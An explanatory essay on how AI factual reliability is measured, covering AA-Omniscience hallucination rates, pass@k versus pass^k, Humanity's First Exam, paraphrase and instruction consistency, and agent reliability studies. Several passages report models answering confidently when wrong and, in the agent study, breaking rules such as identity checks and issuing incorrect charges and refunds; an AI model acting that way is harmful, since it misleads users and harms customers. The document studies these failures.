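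The model has no search engine or documents to consult. It is told to give a short answer and that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. A second model then classifies each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or an abstention. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain is an abstention. A hedged answer also counts as an abstention, such as when a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, even if one of them is right.

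Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partly correct ones, *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for abstentions. The benchmark's three measures are:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate doesn't show how often the model fails to answer correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Its penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. All three formulas treat a partly correct answer the same as an abstention.

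### A worked example from late 2025

These measures can differ widely, as they did for two models from the benchmark's first weeks, whose scores are now of historical interest only. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 54 of every 100 questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 40 of the remaining 46. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, got 16 right and had a rate of 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22 of the remaining 84.

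| Per 100 questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 16 |
| Wrong | 40 | 22 |
| Partly right or no answer | 6 | 62 |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 26% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 43% | 58% |
| Net score, from these figures | 14 | −6 |

Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than Gemini, yet a larger share of its answers were wrong. It abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it could answer so few correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. Given the same 100 questions, Gemini would have produced nearly twice as many false answers as Haiku, although any single answer it gave was more likely to be right.

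Partly correct answers don't change this. According to Jackson and colleagues, every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions, which implies that Haiku gave at least four partly correct answers per 100 questions. If it gave exactly four, the share of its answers that were wrong falls to 52%. Gemini's share is between 40% and 43%, depending on how many of the remaining six questions it answered partly correctly and how many it left unanswered.

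The published figures differ slightly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini's accuracy as 53%, while *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives 54%. Either fits the published net score of 13 after rounding. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The paper gives 26%, and the higher figure would add only one or two wrong answers.

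The formulas can also expose mistakes. The Decoder reports 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5.1. Those figures imply 49 wrong answers per 100 and a net score of −10, but the same article lists GPT-5.1 among the four models with a positive score. The paper reports the 81% rate for GPT-5.1's predecessor, GPT-5.

### "88% of its answers were false"

An 88% hallucination rate does not mean that the model made up nearly nine in ten of its answers, though people often read it that way. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* also defines the rate incorrectly, as incorrect answers divided by total answers. By that definition, Gemini 3 Pro would have been right 54% of the time and wrong 88% of the time, which adds up to 142%.

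TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explains a similar figure, a 91% rate for a related Google model, as meaning that the model would almost always bluff when asked something it did not know. This is close to correct, but "bluff" implies slightly more than the test can show. The benchmark records a wrong answer the same way whether the model was guessing or had some reason to be confident because its training text contained a common mistake.

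A low rate is easy to misread too. A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score is also zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. No model at the time declined every question. But in September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model that small can't contain many expert-level facts, so it presumably declined nearly everything, yet anyone choosing a model by hallucination rate alone would have picked it.

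### Does general ability predict factual reliability?

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability into one score. The index did not include AA-Omniscience when it came out, so researchers could compare the two. A high general score did not reliably predict either broad knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b had strong general scores but guessed so often that they did badly on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model that scored below newer ones on many tests, did well. Among models whose developers publish their parameters, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

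In late 2025, general ability did not bring restraint with it, so confident falsehoods were not just a passing problem of weak models. Even the best models, apart from Gemini 3 Pro, had net scores barely above zero.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Models scored two points lower on average, so the versions are roughly comparable for most models.

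Press reports disagree about one of the most important results, the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience v1.1. The correct figure is 11%, as listed on the benchmark's own results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The page lists 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) also reports a rise from 4% to 11% between the two. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) gives 4.2% for Carbon, a figure taken from the same benchmark.

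Voss probably used Argon's figure by mistake. The article calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. This closely resembles the description in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) of Argon as having the lowest rate of any model scoring 45 or more on the Intelligence Index. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) makes a smaller error by presenting Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, when it was second to Argon.

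The table shows three leading models in October 2026. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5 | 7% |
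| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2 | 4% |

Carbon and Opus 5.5 have almost the same general ability, but their hallucination rates are 39 points apart. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57 on the index, also had a rate of 50%. Argon had the lowest rate of all, but its general score was clearly lower. Among the leading models, general ability still doesn't predict what a model does when it can't answer correctly.

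The general score and the net score look more closely linked than they did at launch. Carbon and Opus 5.5 came first and second on both, and no leading model combined a high general score with a net score below zero, as MiniMax M2 had. But a few top models don't show that the two scores correlate across all models, and part of the link now comes from how the general score is calculated. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the current index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. By a simple calculation, the 5% alone gives Carbon about two points more than Opus 5.5. Carbon led by only one point, so Opus 5.5 would probably have stayed first without the hallucination component.

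The general rankings have since changed. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Google's newer model scored 61 but ranked only third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### What improved in a year

The best net score rose from 13 (Gemini 3 Pro) in November 2025 to 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) in October 2026, far more than the change of version could explain. Most of the difference comes from how often the two models guess. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave only about four more right answers but about 35 fewer wrong ones.

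So current models can answer many questions correctly and decline to answer most of the others, at least when the questions are short ones of this kind, but not all models do. Artificial Analysis puts the highest accuracy on version 1.1 at 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1, but that model's net score is 46. These figures imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. That is more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon gave, despite the higher accuracy.

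The net score can hide such differences. On the original version, Artificial Analysis reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, or 7 to 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. Astra had 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate, or about 19 wrong answers per 100. Astra's extra right and wrong answers nearly cancel out only because the formula gives them equal weight. If the formula subtracted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6.

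Argon's rate also fell from 15% to 4% when the questions changed, while Astra's went only from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions in the old version may have caused a large share of Argon's recorded errors. A few bad questions make little difference to the total for a model with 19 wrong answers per 100, but they could account for much of it for a model with seven. Small differences between very low rates are therefore somewhat suspect.

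AA-Omniscience has other limits. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions might favour related models. More importantly, they chose hard questions. A model that gives 17 wrong answers per 100 on this test will give far fewer on the things most people ask, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many. The test also excludes web search, which many chatbots now use.

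### Other tests that report a hallucination rate

Companies also publish rates from their own tests, and these can be much lower. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while the same model had a rate of about 50% on AA-Omniscience. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement page and found that the 4.2% figure changed to 2% and then, by the following evening, back to 4.2%. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the available model's performance.

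These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the tests may use different questions and divide by different totals, but outsiders can't find out whether they do. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on the model gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of items. A rate without a denominator or a description of the questions is close to useless for comparing models.

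Earlier tests of short factual questions, such as SimpleQA, often report the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. This is the natural figure for someone who already has an answer and wants to know whether to believe it. But it ignores abstentions, so a model that answers one question in a thousand and gets it right scores 100%.

Other tests give the model the facts. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that measures how often models' summaries of a document contain anything the document does not support. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7% on the October 2025 leaderboard, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next model in the series, had a rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience the following month. They are different models, but most of the gap surely comes from the task, because copying facts faithfully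 from a page is much easier than recalling obscure ones or admitting that one can't.

A summary can be faithful to its source document and still be false, because it will repeat any errors in the document. It can also leave out the most important point. A test of faithfulness detects neither problem, and it doesn't measure how the model behaves without a document. It is still the more relevant test for a company that wants a model to summarise its own files.

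Faithfulness is harder to maintain in longer work. In Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis developed with the legal AI company Harvey, models receive case documents for 120 legal tasks and produce finished work. The current version checks each piece against the documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The rule is severe, but a memo with one invented clause may be worse than no memo. Because the score covers the finished work as a whole, it doesn't distinguish a model that hallucinates from one that fails for other reasons.

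HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues (2026), comes closer to the way people use chatbots for research. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, scientific research and programming, each with follow-up questions. The model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program then searches the web, opens the cited source where it can, and checks whether the source supports the claim. The follow-up questions matter because a model may build on its own earlier mistake.

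Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. Search made invented references much rarer, but it did less to prevent the model from citing real sources that don't support its claims. A lawyer who looked up such a reference would find a real case and might not check whether it supports the claim.

HalluHard's rate measures whether sources support a model's claims, which is not quite the same as whether they are true. A true claim counts against the model if its citation is wrong, and a false claim passes if an unreliable source supports it. A model that makes only a few safe claims has fewer chances to fail, so here too a cautious answer can earn a good rate without being much help.

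## Right once and right every time

A hallucination rate is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether a model would get the same questions wrong tomorrow. GPT-4's score of 40 valid plans for 100 Blocksworld puzzles has the same limit. The model might always solve the same 40 puzzles and never the other 60, or it might have a 40% chance at each one. Retrying is pointless in the first case, while in the second it will eventually produce a valid plan for any puzzle, though nobody can rely on a single attempt. Distinguishing the two cases requires running the same task several times.

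### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two similar-looking measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a system has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A system with a 98% chance of success per attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding four times in a row (0.98⁴), and it is almost certain to succeed at least once in four attempts (99.99998%). The gap between the two measures widens with more attempts. A system that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) and a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten (pass^10).

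A benchmark averages these chances over many questions, and the result depends on how the failures are spread. The table shows three imaginary models, each 98% accurate.

| How the model fails | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% chance of success on every question | 100% | 92% |
| Always right on 98% of questions, always wrong on 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Always right on 96% of questions, right half the time on 4% | 99.8% | 96.3% |

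The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 comes entirely from questions that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. The second model has no gap, although it fails as often as the others.

The more useful measure depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. In formal mathematics, a program can check each attempted proof, so 99 failures waste only time if the hundredth attempt works. Pass@k is little use for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, because the person asking can't tell which of several answers is right. Some laws likewise concern what a system could do at its best, while others concern how dependably it works.

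### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind designed Humanity's First Exam to measure consistency. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They used a pilot set of 500 prompts to sort such mistakes into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or doing simple arithmetic, and then wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable by most people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The final exam covers 20 of the abilities and has 136 of these seed questions. Each seed has three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The exam therefore has 136 families of four questions, or 544 prompts, of which 316 include an image.

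Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including some of the smaller, faster ones that companies sell alongside their best. The models had no web search and could not run code. On a single attempt, the top five answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly. The main score, family pass^4, is much stricter. A model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

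By this measure, the top five of the 18 models averaged 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Yet all of the top five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once.

These failures are concentrated in fewer families than random slips would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, the model would get all 16 right in only 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. For a model with 96% accuracy, the lowest among the top five, the same calculation gives 52%, but all five scored at least 80.5%.

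The errors therefore cluster in a few families. Astra was right every time on the great majority but failed 7.6%, or about ten of the 136. The two error rates together imply that it gave nearly five wrong answers out of 16 in a typical failed family. "98% accurate" is thus a poor description of its reliability on almost any particular question, since it is more reliable than that on most simple questions and much less reliable on a few.

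This conclusion depends on a family needing 16 right answers. If it needed only four, independent slips would give Astra a score of 91.5%, very close to the real one, with no sign of clustering. But the count of 16 fits Kelly and colleagues' description of the score, which requires success across both repeated runs and related variants.

With 136 families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of four or five points, so closely ranked models could easily change order. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that DeepMind calculated its margins by resampling whole families. That is the right method if errors cluster within families, because treating the 544 prompts as unrelated would make the scores look more precise than they are.

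Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so prompts with images produced wrong answers at least about twice as often as text-only ones. Extra time to reason also helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. This may be because the model usually makes the mistake when it takes in the picture, and more reasoning about a wrongly perceived scene can't help much.

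### Questions that models had already failed

Every seed question in the exam had already been answered wrongly by at least one of five models, each given four tries, so the exam's error rates do not show how often models get easy questions wrong in general. With 20 tries in total, a question that every model had a 98% chance of answering correctly on each try would be kept about a third of the time. At 99.9% it would be kept about 2% of the time, and at 50% almost always. The filter therefore removed most of the simple questions that models nearly always get right, and someone who asks a chatbot simple questions all day will probably see fewer errors than the exam suggests.

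The filter also widens the gap between pass@4 and pass^4, because it leaves few questions that every model always answers correctly, and such questions add nothing to the gap.

The selection does less to weaken the finding that inconsistency persists in newer models. Kelly and colleagues filtered the questions using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which they ran in May and June 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came later and wasn't used in the filter, but it still failed some of the questions, so at least some weaknesses have carried over from one generation to the next. But the mix of models may have affected the rankings. Because the filter used two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, it had more chances to pick up questions that expose weaknesses found only in Google's or Anthropic's models. This could slightly favour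 OpenAI, whose models had the two highest single-attempt scores.

The comparison with people is weaker than the exam's name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The five best models scored higher than that on the full set of prompts. The raters' results support the claim that people can solve these questions without expertise, but they don't show that people are more consistent than the models. A person who had to answer 16 of these questions without a mistake might well fail too.

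### The same question in other words

Repeating a prompt exactly is a mild test, since people rarely ask for the same thing in the same words. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They compared the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording with the share it answers correctly in every wording. These measures resemble pass@k and pass^k, except that the wording varies between attempts.

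To separate the effect of wording from chance, the researchers set the models to pick the most probable next word every time. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that were too close to the original text. To keep the meaning fixed, they used the same model to check whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program to check that the two versions implied each other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs and judged the questions equivalent in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

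Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 94.0% on the original GSM8K word problems and averaged 89.7% across all the wordings. Results on individual questions were much less stable. For some combinations of model and benchmark, up to 47% of questions received conflicting results in different wordings. The averages changed less because some questions went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right, and these changes partly cancelled out.

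Some of the changes were between a wrong answer and an abstention. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's result for the original wording differed from its most common result across all wordings on 22% of questions. But it answered only 9.1% correctly in the original wording, and its most common result was correct for only 6.8%, so changes to or from a correct answer can account for at most 16 of the 22 points. The rest must be switches between a wrong answer and an abstention, which still matter to the person asking but are a different problem from gaining or losing a correct answer.

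Requiring a model to be right in every wording also makes its score sensitive to flaws in the test. If one paraphrase changes the meaning, a model can fail the whole set by answering that paraphrase correctly. Requiring only one right answer has the opposite weakness, because each extra wording gives the model another chance at a lucky guess. A model's dependable knowledge probably lies somewhere between the two scores. The models in this study, which range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and include several small open ones, are also well behind the current leaders.

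Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested models on slightly changed versions of the same task. They built ten "cousin" prompts for each of the 541 instructions in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Each cousin reworded the instruction, added a harmless extra requirement or altered a detail, so a request for a blog post of at least 400 words might become a request for around 450. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, followed 95.9% of the original instructions but passed all ten cousins in only about 78% of the sets. Independent errors at the original rate would have given 66%, so failures seem to cluster here as well.

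Some failures followed tiny changes. When Dong and colleagues changed the word limit for Qwen3-8B from "at most 600" to "at most 610", many test cases failed. Accuracy also did not fully predict consistency. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, ranked 17th on the original benchmark but seventh on the sets of ten.

Sometimes a model seems inconsistent because of how its answers are scored. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small models multiple-choice science questions. When the prompt told the models to reason before answering, their average accuracy seemed to fall from 80% to 14%. The scoring program had read only the first character of each response, which was now often the start of a word such as "Let" or "First". When a program searched the same responses for the final answer instead, the measured accuracy was 76%.

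### Asking every day for ten weeks

Answers can also change from one day to the next. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked several chatbots' responses to 22 questions by hand, judging whether each answer was accurate, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent and balanced. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

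Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods circulating about the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. There were also a few clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

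This test is closer than the laboratory studies to what users experience, but it is harder to interpret. Between Sunday and Monday a company can update the model or change its instructions, and a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages. A changed answer may therefore have a cause other than chance inside the model, though the cause makes no difference to someone who acted on Sunday's wrong answer.

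Consistent answers can become wrong over time. When a benefit rate changes, a chatbot should change its answer, and one that repeats last year's figure every day is consistent but out of date. Full Fact marks timeliness separately, which helps distinguish a justified change from an arbitrary one. Twenty-two questions, several of them about British rules, are too few to estimate a general error rate but enough to show that a single day's check can mislead.

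### How errors add up over long tasks

Inconsistency matters more when a task has many steps. Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which take a series of actions such as searching, editing files or issuing refunds. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, every step has to be right, and errors are independent and never repaired, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would need to get about 99.5% of its steps right.

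Rojas uses this reasoning to warn that a model with single-try accuracy of 96–98% can fail most multi-step tasks. Under the same assumptions, this holds only for fairly long tasks. The chance of success falls below half after 17 steps at 96% accuracy, and after 35 steps at 98%.

The assumption that nobody repairs an error is the least realistic one. A programmer's agent can run the code, see that a test fails and try again. Suppose a check after each step catches a share *d* of the errors, and a second attempt then succeeds with probability *r*. If the check never rejects a correct step, the chance of getting through a step rises from *p* to

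*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*

The table applies this to 20 steps with an initial success rate of 95%.

| Errors caught | Second attempts that succeed | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% | 36% |
| 80% | 50% | 97% | 54% |
| 80% | 95% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 95% | 99.75% | 95% |

Even one imperfect check with one retry makes a large difference. But the second row is probably closer to reality than the third. The clustering in Humanity's First Exam suggests that mistakes often recur at the same point, so a retry is less likely to succeed than an average first attempt.

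The Riemann proof is an extreme case of what checking can do. If a model wrote 17 million unchecked lines, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the whole proof would be correct about once in 24 million attempts. Lean's checks make a correct proof of this length possible because the mathematician or the model can replace any step that fails. Most ordinary work has no similar check, so a model that gives legal advice or describes a photograph gets no error message when it is wrong.

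A model can sometimes check its own answers. Dong and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy and found that generating several responses and rejecting the poor ones was the most effective. It lifted Qwen3-4B, a very small model, above the best open model in their comparison. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a question before answering it, which recovered some of the answers that the original wording had failed to produce. Both methods need extra computing, and they help least where a model makes the same mistake on every attempt.

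One early error can also spoil the rest of a task. If an agent misreads a customer's booking at the second step, everything that follows may be wrong even if each later step is competent. So the simple formula can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the only way to find out how an agent performs on long tasks is to run it on them.

### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists at Princeton University. The group borrowed its approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat average performance as only one part of safety. It divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between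 them:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar actions and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is how well it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changes in the format of its data.
- **Predictability** is whether it is well calibrated and gives higher confidence to tasks it completes than to those it fails.
- **Safety** here means how often it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

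The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline. They ran each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools, made tools fail at random and asked the agents to rate their own confidence. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because a rare disaster would barely affect an average.

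Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents still often failed tasks that they had completed on another run. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at giving higher confidence to the tasks they completed than to those they failed, and some of the most recent were worse.

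The agents handled tool failures well but often did worse when their instructions were reworded, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. This may be because a failed tool usually returns an error, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas a misunderstood instruction produces no warning. Incorrect charges and refunds, the most common violations on the airline tasks, also give the agent no obvious sign of a mistake.

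The headline result is easy to overread, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency of outcome on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task gets a consistency score of 1, as does one that fails all five. Either four successes or one success gives a score of 0.36. An agent with a 10% chance of completing each task and an agent with a 90% chance would both have a consistency of 0.64, but the second would complete a task five times in a row 59% of the time, and the first almost never. An agent can therefore become far more dependable in the everyday sense while its consistency score stays the same.

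This may also help to explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs vary more. But a small model that fails a hard task every time also gets a perfect score for consistency of outcome. Very high accuracy does guarantee a fairly high score, since an agent that succeeds in 95% of all its runs can't score below 0.81. The persistently low scores therefore mean that there were still many tasks the agents could do only some of the time.

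The study covers two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and predates GPT-6.2 Astra and the other current leading models. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the study's public dashboard, advises developers to repeat such tests regularly because an agent's performance can deteriorate unnoticed.

How much inconsistency is acceptable depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent could be useful to a programmer who reviews every change but a poor choice for issuing refunds on its own. Review takes time, though, and works only if the programmer keeps checking carefully even after the agent has been right nine times in a row.

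## Uneven ability across tasks

A programmer reviewing an agent's work could save time by concentrating on the tasks it is most likely to get wrong. For a junior colleague, those would mostly be the hard tasks, but how hard people find a task is a much poorer guide to whether an AI system will get it wrong.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation, while perception took far more. This is known as Moravec's paradox. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's version, that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

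Language models have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from the one Moravec described. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, cite GPT-3, which in 2020 could do complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Moravec's contrast between reasoning and perception can't explain that failure, because arithmetic was one of the first things computers did well.

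The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment with management consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to receive no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus a short training course on how to use it. The results first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, according to Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), and in a journal in March 2026.

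About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market by completing 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The others advised the fictional chief executive of a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews containing details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given the same material.

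| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: how coherent and persuasive the advice was, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe project, the consultants with GPT-4 did better work and finished about 25% faster. Those who had done worse on a preliminary task improved the most. On the brand case, GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points on average (the paper's abstract reads "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%). The training seems to have made this worse, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. GPT-4 also made the advice more persuasive even when it was wrong, so the bad recommendations would have been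 harder for a manager to spot.

The experiment doesn't measure how much of a consultant's work lies outside the frontier. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the single brand case to defeat GPT-4, testing several versions before using it, and a current model might well solve it. But they did show that skilled people working in their own field could fail to notice when the model was wrong.

### Measuring unevenness

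Dell'Acqua and colleagues found the two sides of the frontier by trial and error. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure how uneven a model is across any set of tasks. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the average human score μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores are spread:

*z* = (*x* − μ)/σ

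If human scores follow a bell curve, a model with a *z* of 1 does better than about 84% of people. Morris and colleagues then cut off extreme values, for example by counting anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. Otherwise one vastly superhuman skill could swamp everything else. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the results over all *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

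*J* = √[Σ(*z* − *z̄*)²/*N*]

An index of zero means that a model is either equally far above people on every task or equally far below them. A model can therefore score zero even if it is worse than the average person at everything.

The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is an American school mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the contest, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its *z* is 1.99. It solved 41% of the puzzles, where the human average was 64.2% and the standard deviation 22.8 points, so its *z* is −1.02. The two *z* values average 0.49, and each is 1.50 away from that average, so *J* is 1.50.

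Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 and 75%, or 2.29 and 0.47 when standardized, which gives an index of 0.91. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the standardized scores. The index fell because the newer model improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.3 on the mathematics.

Gemini had little room left to improve on the mathematics test, where a perfect score of 15 gives a *z* of only 2.50. Some of the apparent smoothing therefore comes from the test having become too easy. A perfect score on the puzzles gives a *z* of 1.57, so a model that made no mistakes on either test would still have an index of 0.47.

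Morris and colleagues use the example as an illustration and don't endorse these two tests. It is still worth checking how much the result changes under other reasonable choices.

| Choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.50 | 0.91 | −0.60 |
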